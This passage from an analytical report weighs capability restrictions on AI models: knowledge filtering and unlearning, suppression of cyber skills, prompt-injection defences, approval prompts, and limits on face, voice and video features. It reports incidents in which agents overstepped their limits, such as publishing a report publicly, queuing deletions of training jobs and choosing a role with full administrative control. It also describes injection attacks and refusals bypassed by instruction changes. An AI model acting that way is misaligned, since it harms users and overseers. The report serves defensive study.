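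Roland and colleagues extended this idea to several subjects. They trained a model of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules on and off gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, with about a fifth of the training compute. When half of the training data was unlabelled, the model with a module removed still predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. For a model trained on filtered data, the figure was 85%. Much of the remaining ability is probably general knowledge of language, which also helps with predicting virology papers. Across versions with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal worked better in larger models.

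### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, so developers have a reason to prefer it. A common method, RMU, trains a finished model until its internal processing of the unwanted subject looks random, while trying to keep its processing of other text the same. This can greatly lower test scores on that subject, but the effect usually doesn't last. Compared with RMU, restoring medical capability in Rathi and Radford's largest models took 13 times as much further training after token removal, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

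In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during training. They removed medical documents from the data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table below compares how much further training models needed to match an unfiltered one.

| Experiment | After RMU | After document filtering | After the new method |
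|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | 13 million tokens | 85–92 million | 92 million (masking) |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, about 1 billion parameters | 0.15 million tokens (RMU after filtering) | 0.10 million | 2.09 million (suppression during training) |

Restoring the model's medical ability took 2.09 million tokens of training text after suppression and 0.10 million after filtering, a difference of about 20 times. But 0.10 million tokens is roughly the length of a novel, and 2.09 million is only about 0.01% of the text the model originally trained on. Neither method would stop an attacker who has the weights and a collection of medical papers.

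That figure isn't directly comparable to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the experiments set different targets. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker trained on medical research papers and succeeded once the model predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model, which had learned from educational web pages. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the style of research papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions about dangerous biology, which is closer to what an attacker needs. The token counts are therefore useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but not for estimating how long a real attack would take.

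### Biological models trained without certain viruses

Models of DNA and proteins learn from biological sequences, so their developers can leave out whole groups of organisms. The Arc Institute led the development of Evo 2, a DNA model trained on genomes from all domains of life. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), Brixi and colleagues reported that the model predicted the excluded viruses' sequences poorly and was close to chance at judging how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses.

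As a similar precaution, the company EvolutionaryScale trained the open version of its protein model, ESM3, without viral proteins or proteins from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) reported that this weakened the model on viral proteins and had little effect on its performance on other proteins.

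Later tests suggest that such gaps are easier to fill than the developers might hope. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, further trained a version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting related viruses it had not seen. On one practical task involving a coronavirus absent from the extra training, it scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it had recovered only a little ability. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that simple formulas could extract some relevant information from the model's internal numbers without retraining it.

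The excluded data covers the viruses that vaccine researchers study, so researchers who want to use such a model for that work also have to make up for the missing data. A sequence model is only one of the tools an attacker would need, so regaining a little predictive skill is still far from making a weapon.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5

Anthropic has tried to limit hacking skill in two released models, in different ways. The first was Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Anthropic tried to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities during training. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 73.8%. Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to a small group, scored 83.1%.

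Opus 4.7 improved considerably in other areas. The Decoder reported that its score on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. This contrast is consistent with successful suppression, but it's weak evidence. Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on BrowseComp, a web-search test, and Anthropic hadn't announced any attempt to reduce that skill. To measure the effect of the suppression, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without it.

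Anthropic left deliberate cyber training out of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, but the model's cyber skills rose anyway. Opus 5 nearly tied with Mythos 5 at finding flaws on a test called OSS-Fuzz. In this test, a model gets a starting point in an open-source program, but no clue about a particular flaw, and has to find a flaw and exploit it. Anthropic used about 830 starting points from 228 projects, and every starting point had at least one known way to make the program crash.

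| Result on OSS-Fuzz | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets with any score above zero | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |

The percentages are shares of targets, not of all the flaws in the software. A model scores above zero if it causes a memory-safety crash, which shows that a flaw exists but doesn't give an attacker control. Both newer models rarely produced complete exploits. Opus 5 did so on about 0.5% of targets and Mythos 5 on about 1.6%, so the threefold difference is based on only 17 successes.

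Opus 5 also scored below Mythos 5 on other tests of writing exploits, though by varying margins. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits in 410 attempts, Mythos 5 produced 132, and Opus 4.8 produced 2. On CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks with many steps, Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the challenges and Mythos 5 solved 47.0%. Anthropic ran these tests with safeguards off, so the scores don't measure what an ordinary user can get from the models.

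Opus 5's general performance did not visibly suffer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports the best results to date on Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA, which test coding and professional work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) notes that Opus 5 beat Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on eight of the 13 benchmarks Anthropic compared, at about half the price.

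Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 does not show that leaving out cyber training made Opus 5 less dangerous or had no downside for Anthropic, because the models may also differ in other ways. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* points out that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, architecture or training methods. If Mythos 5 is larger, for example, it might write better exploits for that reason alone. The fair comparison would be between Opus 5 and a version of it that had cyber training, but no such version is public.

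Anthropic still needed other safeguards after leaving out the training, so it gave Opus 5 almost the same cyber classifiers as Fable 5. It now lets all users search for flaws in source code, which developers need to do to fix their own programs, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often do it.

The gap in exploit writing may be useful, but it could be temporary. The number of complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 in one generation without deliberate cyber training. A later model, Mythos 5.1, has since widened the gap, and Anthropic reports that it substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. But if Opus-class models keep improving in general, their successors may well write exploits as reliably as Mythos 5 does now.

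### Skills that are hard to separate

Dangerous virology depends heavily on facts about particular viruses, and a model that has never read those facts can't easily work them out. Finding a security flaw in a program is much like debugging. A model that understands code well enough to explain why a program crashes has learned most of what it needs to search for crashes an attacker could use.

Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module doesn't contradict this, because they trained it on research papers and measured how well the model predicted other papers, not whether it could break into a computer. They say entangled capabilities limit every method of this kind, since a skill that overlaps heavily with one the developer wants to keep may be impossible to remove cleanly.

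In biology, too, the methods only partly separate the targeted knowledge from related knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much each method raised the model's error on medical questions, which were the target, and on ordinary biology questions. In their largest models, filtering documents raised the error by 1.27 in medicine and 0.44 in biology, so the side effect was about a third as large as the intended effect. Suppression during training raised it by 4.09 and 0.59, so the side effect was about a seventh as large. A developer could use such ratios to choose between methods, but should measure them on the model it plans to release, because the side effects in biology were larger in Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model.

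Leaving a dangerous skill out of training may also become less effective as models grow more capable. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn the skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from material it finds with a search tool. Unlike a weaker model, it could apply the missing facts as soon as it read them, without having learned them in training. They still expect filtering to help, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give a classifier more to detect.

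### Defenders who need the missing skill

The strongest practical objection to leaving a skill out of every version of a model is that the developer then can't give it to vetted users, such as a vaccine laboratory, whereas it could switch off a classifier for them. Anthropic's verification programme can remove Opus 5's blocks for companies that test their clients' security. But even without the blocks, Opus 5 produces a full exploit in only about half of its trials on the Firefox test, so a tester who needs reliable exploits would want access to Mythos 5 instead.

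Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the skill available:

- **Two versions from one training run.** With gradient masking, the developer can keep a copy from before the deletion and offer it to trusted users. Roland and colleagues' modules go further, since the developer can switch on virology for one customer and cybersecurity for another.
- **Later training.** Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and putting the missing material back into a version for trusted users. They found that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so they expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker.
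- **Supplied information.** O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users' models access to a database of the missing facts. The filtered models' ability to use text in front of them, which is a weakness in the hands of an attacker, then becomes useful.

These proposals weaken the objection, but they bring back some of the problems that omission was meant to solve. Once a full version exists, someone can steal it, and the developer has to decide who may use it. A database avoids a second model, but it probably works better for supplying missing facts than for supplying practical skill at a long task such as writing an exploit.

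Leaving a skill out of training is most useful for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't rely on classifiers that users can remove. But the developer also can't give the missing skill only to trusted users. A vaccine laboratory that downloads such a model has to train the virology back in, as an attacker would, and more durable removal makes this harder for both. The laboratory may have better data and more computing power, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding knowledge after the main training may work less well than including it from the start. For a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, a classifier with exemptions for trusted users usually serves defenders better, and omission mainly adds protection against jailbreaks and stolen weights.

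## Limiting an agent's tools and independence: tests and usage data

A developer can also leave a model's skills as they are and restrict what it can do with them. This matters most for agents. If a chatbot misreads a web page, the user gets a bad answer, but an agent that misreads one may send an email or move money.

In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads to turn it against its user. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) treats prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of every language model. Even if developers can't reliably stop a model from obeying planted instructions, they can limit the harm it causes when it does.

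### An email assistant with one power removed

Meta's example is an assistant that summarises new emails, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with hidden instructions to collect private messages and forward them. The attack works because the assistant can read untrusted material, access private data and send messages, and it would fail if the assistant lacked any one of these abilities.

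| Power removed | What the user loses | What the attacker can no longer do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted mail: the assistant opens only messages from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from strangers, such as a new customer | Get instructions to the assistant by writing to the user | Someone takes over a trusted sender's account |
| Access to private data: the assistant works in a test account | Nearly everything an inbox assistant is for | Steal the user's messages | The assistant sends spam |
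| Sending freely: the assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to strangers | Have the messages forwarded to an unknown address | A planted instruction distorts a summary |

The restriction in each row stops the same theft, but some restrictions make the agent much less useful than others. For an email agent, giving up unsupervised sending clearly loses the least usefulness. Meta reaches different conclusions for other agents. A web research assistant can do without private data, and a coding agent inside a company can do without material from unknown authors.

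A developer can't estimate how much risk a tool adds by looking at the tool alone. The ability to send messages adds little risk to an agent with no access to private information, but a great deal to one that reads both spam and bank statements.

### The Rule of Two

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three powers in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable check. An agent may also change powers partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

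mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security commentary, welcomes the rule as a hard boundary. The security company Evoke Security (2025) considers it a good start but not enough, and objects that human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

The diagram that accompanies the rule also overstates how safe the rule makes an agent. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram labels the overlap of any two powers "Safe". In the text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and it excludes spam and the agent's own mistakes.

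Limiting an agent to trusted recipients also leaves a gap, because the agent can still send them the wrong content. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a status report to an approved service. Planted instructions told it to include a secret. When they cut off the agent's network access, no attack caused harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. When a separate program sent approved requests on the agent's behalf, both the uploads and the leak worked again. The tests used one small local model, so the rates may not carry over to other agents, but the gap doesn't depend on the model.

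### What safer designs cost

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent use all three powers but keeps untrusted text away from the part that makes decisions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes and wants it sent to a colleague. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, the work then has three parts:

- A planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the file, has it summarised and sends the result to the colleague.
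- A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
- An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks the developer's security policies before each use of a tool.

If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the planning model never reads it and so can't add that step to the program. The instruction can still make the summary false or influence which of the program's existing steps the agent takes.

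The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The user gets about one-twelfth fewer completed tasks, which seems a small loss for a design that rules out a whole class of attack.

But how much capability a defence sacrifices depends heavily on the tasks. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on AgentDyn, where agents often have to change their plans because of something they read. The table combines its results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the AgentDojo results that Singh and Srinivasa cite. Progent sets rules for which tools an agent may use and with what inputs.

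| Defence | Benchmark | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 46.7% | 0% |
| Progent | AgentDyn | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn | 46.7% | 36.7% |

In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from John. An agent that has to settle its plan before reading anything can't do this, because the steps it needs are in the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most defences can't support tasks like this.

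ROPE, the design by Ma and colleagues, lets the agent plan as it works but checks where sensitive details, such as a payee or an email address, come from. Before the agent starts, a model that sees only trusted information, mainly the user's request, decides which sources may supply each detail. If the user mentions John, for example, the agent may use an address from John's authenticated email but not one from a stranger's web page. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with ROPE and 49.6% without it.

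ROPE still blocks some legitimate work. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. An attacker could have forged the bill, so ROPE refused the payment. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked something, 83 failed for this reason. These refusals are a precaution, because nothing in the bill itself distinguishes a genuine account number from a planted one.

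CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. *AgentSys* (2026) found that it cut GPT-4o-mini's success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by more than half. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark of professional tasks shared by several agents and found that CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points.

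The strongest models may also gain less protection from CaMeL. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. An improved version of CaMeL, which also separates instructions from data when one agent passes work to another, reduced the rate to zero. But most of the successful attacks were against older models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

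A loss of 13 points is harder to justify if the model already resists nearly every attack. However, these attacks didn't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested. The loss is easier to justify for an agent that handles payments, where an attacker has reason to keep trying, than for one that sorts a hobbyist's photos.

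Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program covering everything the screen might show. The average program needed about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The paper reports that the agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when it had five attempts at each task and any success counted, but 28% with one attempt. Attackers could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan.

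Some newer designs restrict agents with little loss in task performance. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the agent write its actions in a restricted programming language. Before a program runs, a compiler rejects it if it could pass secret data to a tool with outside access. They found no significant loss in task performance. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a system that stops only the offending process or connection, so the agent can try another way. The system lowered task success by an average of 0.7 points.

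Such results may not transfer to a developer's own product. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style design to agents that work through a command line. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut task success by 64–75% on three of the four models with data. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but a developer who uses a published design will also have to adapt it.

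### Degrees of independence

Besides limiting an agent's tools, a developer can decide how much it does without its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

1. **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
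3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it needs permission, for example before a risky action.
5. **Observer:** the agent works alone, and the user can only monitor it.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. The same model with the same tools could research the economic effects of AI at any of the five levels of autonomy. Autonomy is also separate from the range of actions open to the agent. An agent that can only use a calculator could run all day unsupervised and do little harm. A developer can therefore compensate for more independence with fewer tools, or for more tools with less independence.

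In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build agents with the highest level of autonomy. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

One argument starts from the premise that people give up control as an agent becomes more autonomous. It uses a five-level scale that runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to a model that writes the program. That premise is plausible, but Feng's calculator agent shows that control also depends on what the agent can access.

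They also argue that the risks grow as people give up control. Errors build up over many steps, and an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Their evidence comes from research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports. These sources can show that a risk exists and how it might grow, but not how quickly, so they can't show how much control people can give up before the harm outweighs the benefit.

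They also find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy that would justify the risk. They acknowledge the opposing view that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. That reply is persuasive as long as the remaining control makes the system only slightly less useful. Requiring a person to approve every step of a week's research would make it much less useful.

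Finally, they argue that human judgement can catch a machine's mistakes. In 1980, US computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. But those people had independent evidence to check, which a user approving an unfamiliar command often lacks.

The conclusion also depends on how strictly one reads the definition of a fully autonomous agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that no such agents are in operation yet. But coding agents routinely write and run new code, which is how Mitchell and colleagues describe the top level in their table of levels. If the words "beyond predefined constraints" exclude agents confined to a sandbox, Mitchell and colleagues' rule forbids few current products and leaves developers to decide which constraints to keep.

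### Whether approval prompts reduce risk

Asking for approval is the most common way to keep a person involved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how people respond, using data from millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. This suggests many of them had moved from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in.

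In agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications without being able to see everything in the customers' systems. But if the 0.8% figure is roughly right, a developer could require approval only for irreversible actions and interrupt a typical user about eight times per 1,000 calls.

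Asking users to approve every action works much less well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of actions if 97% were safe. Judging whether the prompts reduce risk requires knowing how many of the dangerous actions people stop.

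Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the test replaced one ordinary approval prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode, which replaces these prompts with an automated classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share to 89.6%.

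The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But carelessness about other people's code doesn't easily explain why the share of dangerous commands they stopped fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because users who don't have to approve each step can give the agent longer tasks.

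A measure that stops 13.6% of the harm passes the cost-benefit test only if its downsides are very small. At that rate, the restriction in the first row of the theory section's invented example would prevent 0.87 units of harm instead of 5.76. Approval prompts therefore reduce risk, but by much less than a developer would assume if they counted every prompt as a careful human check.

People seem to pay more attention when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety. Even so, asking people to approve a plan and a few irreversible actions looks like a better use of their attention than asking about every command. Designs like CaMeL would make this easier because they produce the whole plan before the agent acts.

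The testing company Trajectory Labs also made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average when the models ran with neither permission prompts nor auto mode, so auto mode's classifier had very little left to catch. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. In a separate exercise, the AI safety company Apollo Research built attacks specifically to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

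Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant prompts don't work but wants more independent evidence for their replacement. Willison, a software developer whose earlier warning about the same three powers helped inspire Meta's rule, points out that a classifier that stops 89% of dangerous commands misses 11%, and that it may not recognise a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This rules out more tasks, but it doesn't depend on a person or machine recognising the attack.

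### Default settings and incidents

Default settings matter because many users never change them. Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, users had to switch it on, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as disabled by default in the desktop app. In August it became the default for new sessions on most plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

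Claude Code's auto mode gives the agent more independence but keeps some limits. It is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

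Developers have been more cautious about payments. Mitchell and colleagues reported in early 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own. In Meta's design for a travel assistant, the user confirms every booking or deposit. This takes little effort, because people make few such payments and can easily judge whether the hotel and the price are right.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

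- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control.

Anthropic doesn't attribute any of these to an attacker. The agent was trying to finish its task and had permissions the task didn't need. The models that reached real outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026 also had permissions they didn't need. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. If the account that set up the billing access had been unable to grant administrative rights,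 no classifier would have been needed to detect the mistake.

HackerNoobTips (2026), a blog and not a strong source, reports that in March an internal agent at Meta posted advice on a company forum without human approval. The advice was wrong, and the events that followed reportedly exposed company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Approving each post would have taken Meta's engineers a few seconds, but it would have helped only if the approver had noticed that the advice was bad.

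## Case reports: voices, faces and images of real people

Functions that recognise or copy a particular person are easier to single out than an agent's risky abilities. A model can describe a photograph without naming anyone in it and read a text aloud without copying a stranger's voice. If developers can ever remove a lot of risk by giving up a little performance, they should be able to do it here.

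### Faces: GPT-4 with vision

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with vision, or GPT-4V, in 2022. The model accepts images as well as text, and it had learned to recognise some people from pictures on the internet. In Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the model could mainly identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not the company's other employees.

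OpenAI had several reasons to hold this skill back. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data, including faceprints. The model could also misidentify people, for example by giving one technology executive another's name. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-4V to refuse when a user asks who is in a picture or whether two pictures show the same person. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model refused more than 98% of such requests in internal tests.

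The loss was an inconvenience for most users but more serious for blind users. Be My Eyes, a company that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, had been testing the model since March 2023. Its test group grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000 by September, and they asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. One of them, Jonathan Mosen, used the app to tell the shampoo from the shower gel in a hotel bathroom. The app then stopped giving him any information about faces, which it obscured for privacy reasons.

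Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) stressed that users were asking for descriptions of faces, not names. Without descriptions, they found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The first safeguard had blocked both description and identification, although most of the privacy risk came from identification. A week later, OpenAI announced that it was designing a way for the app to describe faces without identifying anyone. That would restore much of what the testers had lost, though not the ability to recognise a friend across a room. OpenAI left open whether blind people should get an exception that allowed this.

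OpenAI's models continued to refuse to identify people after GPT-4V. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 100% on ordinary tests of these refusals. On requests designed to get around them, o3 scored 95% and o4-mini 88%, compared with 77% for the earlier o1. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, forbid customers to build facial recognition databases without consent or to identify people remotely in public spaces in real time. They don't expressly forbid asking who is in a single photograph, although their general ban on compromising other people's privacy could cover some cases.

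In 2025, models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named Barack Obama from a photograph, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined. Both named him after a change to their instructions, so their training had hidden the skill without removing it.

The refusals probably prevented little harm in 2023. Clearview AI and PimEyes, which search the internet for matching faces, could already find private individuals whom GPT-4V could not recognise. In 2024 two Harvard students connected smart glasses to PimEyes and identified strangers in public. A language model helped them sort the results, but PimEyes matched the faces. The restriction also removed little useful capability once blind users could get descriptions again. It may matter more for later models, which can use details from an image to search the web.

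### Voices: Voicebox and Voice Engine

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023. Given two seconds of someone's speech, the model could read out any text in a similar voice. It could also remove the sound of a barking dog from a recording or replace a misspoken word. Meta published a paper and audio samples but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse. Later that year it presented a successor, Audiobox, with a public demonstration. Users had to read out changing phrases to show that the voice was their own.

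OpenAI developed a similar model, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and described it publicly in March 2024. It needed a 15-second sample. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gives specific examples of the benefits. Doctors used a video from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Another partner used it to give feedback to community health workers in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. People who cannot speak could choose a voice that didn't sound robotic and keep it across languages.

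OpenAI feared that people would use the model for impersonation, particularly in an election year. It chose to "preview but not widely release" the technology, and let a small group of partners use it on condition that the original speaker consented and that listeners knew the voice was artificial. It also argued that anyone releasing such technology broadly, including OpenAI, should check that speakers are knowingly adding their own voices and keep a list of prominent people whose voices the service will not copy.

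Most of OpenAI's customers could still use Voice Engine without being able to clone anyone's voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explains that the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023, using a few selected voices. Someone who wants to hear a recipe while cooking needs a pleasant voice, but it doesn't have to be a particular person's. Preset voices therefore keep nearly all the everyday benefit while preventing users from choosing someone to impersonate.

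Preset voices don't remove every problem. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a preset called Sky after the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her, although OpenAI maintained that it had hired a different actor. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a later model that produces speech directly, describes rare cases in testing in which the model unexpectedly answered in a voice like the user's. OpenAI added a classifier that cuts off the conversation if the model's voice departs from the preset.

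Neither Voicebox nor Voice Engine appears to have become a voice-cloning tool open to everyone. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI has since offered custom voices to eligible customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. This is trusted access, and the consent requirement resembles the check that OpenAI proposed in 2024.

By then other companies had made cloning cheap. ElevenLabs, a speech company, opened its service to the public in January 2023, before Meta announced Voicebox. A year later, New Hampshire voters received calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording with ElevenLabs' software told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. In 2025 Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical way to check that the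 speaker had agreed to be cloned.

When Meta and OpenAI held back, both the harm and the benefit largely moved to other companies. A fraudster needs only one careless vendor, so holding back can't have prevented much fraud. Patients could also go elsewhere, and ElevenLabs gives free access to people who are losing their speech.

OpenAI also hoped that its preview would give institutions time to prepare, and urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Delay helps only if institutions use the time, and in July 2025 Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some banks still accepted voice as proof.

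### Video: Sora

When OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, only a small set of invited testers could make videos of humans, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). In *Sora is here*, OpenAI promised to extend uploads of people to more users as it improved its protections against deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people.

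Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with an app for sharing videos. Users could record their own likeness, which OpenAI called a cameo, and decide who could use it. The launch rules in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) barred videos of any other real person, and users could not ask for a public figure by name. This ruled out videos of celebrities and of friends who hadn't signed up, but users could still make videos of invented people.

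OpenAI had tested its filters on thousands of prompts written to defeat them. The filters caught 98.4% of unsafe sexual content involving someone's likeness and passed 97.6% of the harmless videos in that category. But the published results had no category for the videos that caused the trouble, which were ordinary videos of people who hadn't consented.

Within three weeks, realistic videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police (Michigan Public, 2025). OpenAI blocked his likeness after his estate complained, though it also saw a free speech interest in depicting historical figures (Fortune, 2025). That concern is reasonable, since a history teacher and a racist might both ask for a video of King, but OpenAI had not settled in its launch rules how to treat the dead.

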